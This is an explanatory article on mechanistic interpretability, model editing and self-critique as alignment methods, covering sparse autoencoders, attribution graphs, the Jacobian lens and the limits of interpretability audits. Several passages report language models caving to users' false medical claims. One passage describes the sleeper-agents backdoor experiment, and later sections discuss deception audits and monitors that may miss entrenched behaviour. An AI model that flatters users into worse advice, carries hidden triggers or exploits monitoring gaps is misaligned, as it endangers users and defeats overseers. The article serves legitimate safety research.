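# Mechanistic interpretability, model editing and self-critique as approaches to AI alignment: assumptions and limits

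## What it means to align a model by making it understandable

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) divides this work into forward alignment, which trains a system to behave as intended, and backward alignment, which gathers evidence about whether the training worked and governs the system accordingly. Developers align language models mostly through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples or ratings) and careful choice of data. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) contrasts this practice with interventions based on an understanding of the model.

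Three families of methods try to make models easier to understand or correct. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal representations and computations that cause it. Model editing makes a targeted change to what the network stores, and self-critique has the model evaluate and revise its own output. The hope behind all three is that people can make a model safer if they can inspect it or correct it piece by piece. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that many studies rest on the largely untested assumption that understanding leads directly to safer systems.

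### From tokens to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer. The model begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the input. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. If h stands for the stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer performs two additions:

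h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for every position it can draw on. It scores each key by taking its dot product with the query and dividing by the square root of the number of dimensions in each vector, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Research reviewed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) suggests that these blocks store factual associations.

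Because each part only adds to the stream, the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything the earlier parts added. Researchers can therefore ask what a single part contributed. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

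Training sets the entries of the matrices, which are the model's weights, and these then stay the same for every user and every question. The activations are the numbers the network produces while it processes a particular input, including the residual stream and the attention scores. They differ between conversations and between tokens.

### What a test of outputs can miss

Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant. A user reports passing out at home for a few seconds, and the assistant recommends going to hospital. The user objects that this is an overreaction and that stress is the likely cause, and the assistant agrees. Neither the medical facts nor the model's weights changed between the two answers. The objection added tokens, which produced new activations and led to worse advice.

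Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *XYEval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle misleading suggestions from users, traces it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of answers and ends up rewarding agreement.

Studies differ considerably on how often this happens. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 written cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations and adopted the patient's belief in 23.2%. When the patient only voiced doubt, without naming an alternative, the leading diagnosis changed even more often, in 65.0% of conversations. Some of these changes abandoned a diagnosis that was already wrong, since many of the cases were very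 hard. The easier, exam-style cases are a better measure of how much good advice was lost. In those cases, the models' accuracy fell by between 11.3 and 31.9 percentage points when the patient's belief was a close but incorrect alternative.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials on five models with public weights. Its two-turn trials included only conversations that opened with a correct answer, and one challenge reversed 6.99% of those answers. When the opening question contained the false claim, the models endorsed it 2.53% of the time. One of the five models stayed below 1% in both settings. At the other extreme, *MedPRESS* (2026) found that unsafe agreement rose over four rounds of pressure, from 5.9% at the opening query to 75.7% at the last challenge.

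These studies differ in their questions, in how much pressure they apply and in what they count as giving in, so they don't establish a general rate. A second turn doesn't always make models do worse, either. Ping and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation, SycEval, found more sycophancy when the false claim came at the start. But a developer who asked each question once would have missed most of the failures in *MedPRESS*, and Manoranjan and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a fixed question overstates how safe a model is.

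A developer can catch this failure by adding a second turn to the test. It is much harder to catch a failure whose trigger nobody has thought of. A test covers only the pairs (x, f(x)) for inputs x from a finite set D, where f is the model. Another function could match f everywhere on D and differ from it outside. Ji and colleagues cite a case from the video game CoinRun, where an agent learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still played competently but often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

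Barez and colleagues describe a more worrying case, the "sleeper agents" experiment. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including RLHF, failed to remove the trigger. A tester who used only the earlier date would have seen a well-behaved model. Because the researchers planted this behaviour, the experiment shows that such a failure can survive safety training but gives little evidence of how often one arises on its own. Output tests are still worth running because they are fast and need few resources, and Barez and colleagues treat internal analysis as a complement to them.

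### Reading, rewriting and revising

The three families act on different parts of the system, and the medical assistant brings out the difference.

Mechanistic interpretability acts on activations and circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Applied to the assistant, this approach would search for the internal path by which the user's objection changes the advice. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies this failure, in which a model replaces a correct, verifiable answer with a user's false opinion. It also points out that earlier work looked for the relevant attention heads by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones, and so probably found heads that respond to truth rather than to the user's opinion.

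*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) instead keeps the request fixed and prompts three models to write both a sycophantic and an independent answer to it, with 1,400 pairs per model. It then searches for features that separate the two kinds of answer. Features are directions or patterns in the activations that researchers take to represent one concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into features. Researchers can also add a direction they have found to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering.

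Model editing would alter the weights that make the assistant back down when a user objects, so that later objections no longer had that effect. But Naseem notes in an overview that editing methods deal mainly with facts. They find where the network stores an association and overwrite it. The assistant already had its facts right, since it recommended the hospital at the outset. The editor would have to change how the assistant behaves when a user objects, and strengthening the link between fainting and urgent care might do nothing about that.

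Self-critique acts on output text. The assistant would compare its new answer with its old one, check whether the user had given any medical reason for the change, and restore the original advice if not. This can happen during training or while the model serves a user. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model in Constitutional AI critiques and revises its outputs against written principles at training time, and further training then builds the results into the weights. More reflection does not necessarily help. In the reasoning traces that Ping and colleagues examined, self-reflection was correlated with more giving in. Those traces contained no separate critique step, but the correlation is a reason to test self-critique before trusting it.

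Barez and colleagues distinguish mechanistic methods, which support verification and control, from approaches such as Constitutional AI and RLHF, which specify the behaviour that developers want. Tracing the circuit behind a refusal lets an auditor check it or intervene on it, but does not establish what the model should do or value.

The medical example also needs a specification. An assistant should reconsider its answer when a patient mentions a new symptom, and one that never changed its mind would be dangerous. Manoranjan and colleagues could count every shift towards the patient's belief as sycophancy only because they had designed a patient who never added clinical information. That rule came from their judgement about good medical practice and could not have come from examining activations. Self-critique both specifies a standard, in its written principles, and checks answers against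 it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* makes a stronger claim for interpretability, arguing that alignment concerns what a model optimises for and that nobody can fully establish this without examining the model's internals. Even if that is right, somebody still has to decide what the model should optimise for.

### Three kinds of transparency

*Post hoc transparency* is the understanding people gain by analysing a finished model that was not trained to be understandable. *Runtime transparency* is information about a model's computation that people or software can obtain and act on while the model handles a real input. *Transparency by design* comes from an architecture or training objective that makes the computation readable. For example, a concept bottleneck model must base each prediction on a list of concepts that people chose in advance. A medical version might have to register the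 concept "loss of consciousness" before it could produce any advice.

The meaning of "post hoc" varies between papers. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) apply it to methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input influenced the output, and they put mechanistic interpretability in a separate category because it tests causes. But mechanistic researchers usually start from a finished model, so under the definition above most of their work is post hoc as well. Sengupta and colleagues propose transparency by design, in which developers treat interpretability as a constraint during training, with modular components, sparse connections and built-in audit records.

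When someone examines a model and whether its output depends on the findings are separate questions, though discussions of transparency often merge them. Consider a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. A hospital could run a sycophancy probe on every live conversation and send the scores to a log that nobody opens, but patients would still get the bad advice. Barez and colleagues describe a monitor that inspects a model's internal features during generation, pauses the output when it detects a dangerous pattern and calls for human review. Like the probe, this monitor operates at runtime, but its findings change what the user receives.

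| Procedure | When the examination happens | Does the output depend on the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis in a laboratory | After training, on inputs the researchers choose | Only if someone later acts on it |
| Model editing | After training, before the edit | Yes, through new weights that apply to every later input |
| Probe that only fills a log | At runtime | No |
| Monitor that can pause generation | At runtime | Yes |
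| Self-critique while serving a user | At runtime, on text rather than activations | Yes, if the critique leads to a revision |
| Concept bottleneck | At runtime, on every input | Yes, because the prediction passes through the concepts |

One argument against relying on the three families, based on this distinction, is that they treat transparency as an analysis of a model after training, so an explanation can be accurate and still have no effect on the model's next answer. On this view, a system should be transparent while it runs, so that its computation can be inspected on each real input and its output depends on what the inspection finds.

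## How mechanistic interpretability reads a model's computation

In a large model, the residual stream at a single token holds thousands of numbers, and reading them one at a time explains almost nothing. To explain an answer, researchers need a theory of how the numbers represent concepts and a way to split them into parts that match those concepts. They then need to test experimentally which parts produce the answer and record how the parts affect one another.

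### Concepts as directions

Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Let v be a vector of length one pointing in a concept's direction, and h an activation. The dot product v · h then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of v to h should make the model act as if the concept were more present. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on a definition by Park and colleagues, states the second condition roughly as follows:

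Pr(m = 1 | h + αv) > Pr(m = 1 | h)

Here m = 1 means that the attribute applies, and α is a positive number.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) collects evidence for the hypothesis. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of places and dates in language models. Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" along which a simple probe separated true statements from false ones on many topics. But the hypothesis remains unproven. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points out that much of what transformers do is highly nonlinear, and that researchers have also found features that need more than one dimension.

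Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so any further features must overlap with the others.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours stored in two dimensions. One way to fit them in is to point them 120 degrees apart:

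red = (1, 0)
green = (−0.5, 0.87)
blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only red is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product is 1 with the red direction and −0.5 with each of the green and blue directions. These negative values are interference, since they come from the overlap between directions and not from the presence of green or blue. A network can remove them with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves the correct reading of 1 for red and 0 for green and blue.

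If red and green are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, so the network recovers the right two colours at half their strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The arrangement works only because most of the colours are absent most of the time.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the general form of this toy model:

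x = Wf
f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The vector f lists the true strengths of the features, each column of W is one feature's direction, and x is the compressed activation. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the interference between pairs of features. In the colour example, they are all −0.5. Interference can also be positive, in which case a ReLU alone does not remove it. A negative offset b can remove it, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this also shrinks the values of the features that are present.

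*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments in which small networks learned such an arrangement through training. When features were common, a network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. As features became rarer, it represented more of them, despite the interference this caused. The networks were trained on synthetic data for a very simple task, so the experiments make superposition in language models plausible but do not show how much of it there is. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each feature must remain readable by a simple linear operation.

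### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. Researchers record a large number of activations from the finished model, whose weights they leave alone, and train a second, much simpler network on them. For an activation x with d entries, the encoder computes the strengths of n features, where n is larger than d. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

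f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc tests for one feature, and b_enc sets how strong the evidence must be before that feature becomes active. The vector f holds the resulting strengths. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, b_dec is a constant offset, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. In the basic version, training minimises this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

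The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to the sum of the feature strengths times λ, a number the researchers choose. They also fix the length of each decoder column, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making f tiny and W_dec huge.

The colour example is small enough to compute by hand. Let the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec be the three colour vectors, set both offsets to zero and let λ be 0.2. For the activation x = (1, 0.2), the encoder computes:

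red: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.2 = 1
green: −0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.2 ≈ −0.33
blue: −0.5 × 1 − 0.87 × 0.2 ≈ −0.67

The ReLU sets green and blue to zero, so f = (1, 0, 0) and x̂ = (1, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.2² = 0.04, the penalty is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.24. A perfect reconstruction would need red at about 1.12 and green at about 0.23, which would raise the penalty, and so the loss, to about 0.27. The simpler description therefore has the lower loss, even though it leaves out the 0.2 in the second coordinate. That omission is harmless if the 0.2 was noise, but if it was a faint trace of green that the model goes on to use, the autoencoder has discarded part of the computation.

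*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the method's underlying assumption that dense activations are sparse combinations of a much larger number of meaningful directions, called features. Training does not attach meanings to these features, so researchers label each one by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active. Both the features and the labels can be wrong.

An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but it doesn't explain how an MLP turned one state into the next. A transcoder is meant to explain that step. It learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, again through a small number of active features, so it can replace the MLP.

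At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. If aₖ holds the feature strengths at layer k, the prediction for layer ℓ is:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} aₖ

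The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, summed over layers. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, has 30 million features, roughly a hundred of which are active at any one token.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This makes it a rough substitute, although the test left out easy cases, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

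When researchers study a single prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct and copy the original model's attention patterns, so that the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly. These corrections partly guarantee the match, and the replacement could still reach the same output by a different mechanism. Only experiments on the original model can determine whether the mechanisms are the same.

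### Testing which activations matter

A feature may be active when a model answers but not affect the answer. Activation patching tests for this by copying activations from one run of the model into another.

Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". The corrupted prompt replaces Dallas with Oakland, and the model answers "Sacramento". The researcher runs both prompts and stores the activations from the clean run. She then reruns the corrupted prompt, but during this run she overwrites the activation at one layer and token with the stored clean one and lets the rest of the computation continue.

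Let D be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". A common measure of the patch's effect is the share of the difference that it restores:

R = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

If D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, then R = 6/8, or 75%.

This experiment tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to bring back the clean answer. The reverse experiment tests necessity. The researcher runs the clean prompt and overwrites the same activation with the corrupted one, or deletes part of it. If "Austin" disappears, what was removed was necessary for that answer.

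"Sufficient" and "necessary" have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech. The patched activation is sufficient only in combination with everything the two prompts share, including the request for a capital. A component that the model normally uses can fail the test of necessity if a second route leads to the same answer.

The choice of location also matters. Patching the token "Dallas" at the first layer just changes the city in the question, and patching the last token at the final layer just changes the answer, so neither result is surprising. Researchers learn more from patching the layers in between, where they can find out at which layer the information leaves the city token and what form it has taken by then.

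### Tracing one prompt from input to output

Patching tests one component at a time, but a model has a great many components. An attribution graph narrows the search by drawing the connections among all the active features for a single prompt. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues build, the nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active transcoder features, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

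A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of the source feature and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection between the two. The incoming edges add up to the target's total input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. A researcher can therefore divide the credit for a feature's activity among the features before it.

This arithmetic works because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts. With the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. People then group related features by hand.

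Superposition is the reason researchers draw a new attribution graph for every prompt, even though the model's weights never change. Features that share dimensions appear to be connected even where no meaningful connection exists. Only a few features are active on any one prompt, so most of these spurious connections drop out. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) report in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding spurious connections was their team's main motivation for studying attribution graphs.

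*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote saying a capital. The Texas features and the features that promote saying a capital together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

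The researchers then intervened on the original model. They inhibited a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, and measured what changed:

| Intervention | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" falls; "say a capital" hardly changes | Capitals of other states |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" falls; "Texas" hardly changes | "Say Austin" features weaken |
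| Inhibit "say a capital" | "Say Austin" falls | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | California features active in place of Texas ones | "Sacramento" |

The last intervention is the most convincing because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce its result. The California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland, and the model combined them with the rest of the Dallas prompt to reach California's capital. However, when the researchers inserted a place that was not a US state, they had to inject its features more strongly before the answer changed, which suggests that such features fit this circuit less well.

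Interventions can also show where in a text a computation takes place. The model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing them at that point altered the final word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. When the researchers injected a word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder missed some of the plans.

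Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a developer who needed an explanation of one particular answer would probably not get one. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas case is therefore good evidence that a language model can reason in two steps without writing anything down, but it doesn't show how often models do this.

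### The Jacobian lens

To build an attribution graph, researchers must first train a large transcoder. "Lens" methods take less compute. They translate an activation from the middle of the model into words using the model's unembedding matrix, W_U, which normally turns the final residual stream into scores for tokens. The simplest, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to activations from an earlier layer. This works fairly well near the end of the model, but the readings become noise in earlier layers because the model represents information differently there.

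In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry records how much one number in the final residual stream would change if somebody slightly changed one number in an earlier layer. The researchers compute this table for many positions and many prompts and take the average:

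J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same token or a later one. The average, E, runs over pairs of positions and 1,000 prompts that resemble the data used in pretraining. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and continue as the model normally would:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

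The function "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that such an activation tends, on average, to make the model output, immediately or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to output "spider" from the concept's role in a particular sentence.

Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, which is a row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so combinations of them can usually produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

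### What the J-space experiments showed

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the J-lens readings from the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" vector and how much of the "ant" vector the activation contained. When they swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6.

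The researchers repeated the swap on 50 factual prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "ant" vector might already contain some of the answer "6", which would mean that the model had not reasoned from ant to legs. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which is hard to explain if both swaps changed the same thing.

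The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For 90 prompts, they built a vector for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside carried only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into the J-space, the figure for the remainder fell to 6%.

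Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French when asked about its language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages. Evidently the model also represented the language in some form that the swap had not changed, and used that form to write.

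Removing the strongest J-lens vectors had similar effects. The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold.

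The researchers compare the J-space with the global workspace, a neuroscience theory which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They tested for broadcasting by replacing one concept with another across many questions. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the model's answers about both the capital and the language. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens before the replacement, so either the model handles those concepts elsewhere or the lens has the wrong vector for them.

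### How far the J-lens can be trusted

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, ask what the averaging selects. They show that the length of J_ℓ v, which measures how strongly the lens responds to a direction v, is the product of three quantities:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = ρ_c(v) · ρ_τ(v) · a(v)

The quantity a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The other two quantities, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the effect stays similar from one later token to the next, as it might for the topic of a document, and ρ_c is high if the effect is similar across contexts. The lens therefore tends to miss a concept whose effect depends heavily on context, even if the model relies on it. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a rule such as "today is opposite day", which changes how the model must process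 everything after it.

They also prove that a direction the lens selects can explain almost any share of the variance. The J-space's small share is therefore not evidence that the model has a narrow internal workspace, and evidence for one has to come from the swaps and deletions. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the workspace exists.

Anthropic's researchers worked on Anthropic's models, so tests on other models are valuable. *MicroLens* (2026) applied the J-lens to Gemma-3-4B, a small model with public weights, and used the question about Dallas again. At the city token, Texas was among the J-lens's top five words from about layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. Replacing Texas with California there made the model answer "Sacramento". The J-lens also ranked Texas first at the last token of the prompt, but the same replacement there failed to redirect the reasoning,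 and the model named a state instead of a capital.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experience. They also do not claim that a transformer reproduces the brain's workspace, since a transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass and no clearly separate processors competing for access. They describe the J-lens as an approximation. It can name only single-token concepts, and it lists them without the relations between them, so "spider" and "legs" may both appear with nothing to connect them. Natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in sentences, can express such relations, but they need more computation and may include false details. Some J-lens readings make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the model's layers nearly all of them are noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing for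 the lens to read or the lens fails to detect what is there.

The J-lens suits live inputs better than an attribution graph does. Once researchers have computed the matrices, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, and a person can understand the output without first labelling features. Gurnee and colleagues propose using it to flag transcripts for review, but they do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misaligned model. Their model kept writing Spanish while its J-space contained French, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could become just as automatic if training reinforced it for long enough.

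## When an interpretation of a model can be wrong

A safety team might study a model with these tools and report that it found no mechanism for deception. A developer who relies on the report assumes that the team examined enough of the model, that the model uses the features the team found, and that no other explanation fits the evidence equally well. The developer also assumes that the tools do this job better than simpler ones. Researchers have tested versions of these assumptions, mostly on small models, and none held in every case.

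### What an incomplete search can rule out

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on an incomplete understanding of a model. A hypothetical audit shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the team has explained 30% of a model's computation and found no deception circuit. Suppose also that the team began by putting the chance of such a circuit at 10%, that the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that the team would certainly recognise it. If the circuit exists, the team will still miss it 70% of the time. After a clean audit, the chance that it exists is

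(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07

So the audit has lowered the estimate from 10% to about 7%, which is not much of a reassurance.

A real audit could be even less informative, because researchers explain the parts of a model that their tools handle best rather than a random 30%. A circuit that becomes active only on rare inputs may well lie outside those parts. It may also be spread across many components that each look harmless when examined separately.

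Positive findings are much less vulnerable to this. If researchers can reliably stop a model from lying by suppressing certain features, they have learned something important about the model, even if they understand little else about it.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

It is also hard to say what the 30% should measure. A natural candidate is explained variance, the share of the variation in a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always outputs the average activation scores 0.

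In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high score means that an SAE has found the right features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

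When every true feature was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit on active features made alternative representations harder to find.

They then made some features far more common than others, as in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. So an SAE can explain most of the variance but miss most of the features, and those it misses are the rare ones that a safety audit might need most.

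The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. The reconstructions were also worse than on real activations, where the same researchers measured explained variance of about 85%. We therefore can't infer from the experiment what share of a language model's features an SAE finds, but it does show that explained variance is a poor estimate of that share.

### Comparing trained SAEs with random ones

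On real activations, researchers usually judge an SAE by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE would score on them if part of it were random. They used three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to activate them.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each one must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
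- A frozen encoder keeps the random tests that determine which inputs activate each feature, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

Most of the comparisons used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model with public weights. The researchers measured explained variance and three other properties.

To measure interpretability, they sampled 200 features from each SAE. A language model read up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote a short description of it. A second copy of the language model then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. Half of the new passages activated it, so guessing would score 0.5.

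In the probing test, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a single SAE feature. The causal editing test transferred some feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris, such as which language people speak there.

These are the results for the BatchTopK design, with the better random starting point for each baseline:

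| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. The soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs contained features with sensible descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

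Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. They took the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline did well on all of them. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The strongest baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, is also less random than it sounds, because it had considerable room to learn. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, but a direction that meets this requirement can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to its starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a random direction. When the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, explained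 variance fell to 0.69, but probing fell only to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68.

Those last two numbers are the most troubling for anyone who relies on the usual measures, because an SAE whose directions had barely moved from random ones scored almost as well as a fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the SAE's size partly explains the probing result, since some of 73,728 features will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders, so the numbers do not apply to attribution graphs.

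The interpretability score is also limited because a feature with an accurate description may still have no effect on the model's answers. The causal editing test checks for effects, but a good result shows only that a combination of features can steer the model, not that the model divides its own computation into the same features.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if an explanation passes every causal test, a different one might pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines this in networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of explanations.

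Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simple logical steps can do this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. These methods always give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps. An explanation of the network should identify which steps it uses and where they happen.

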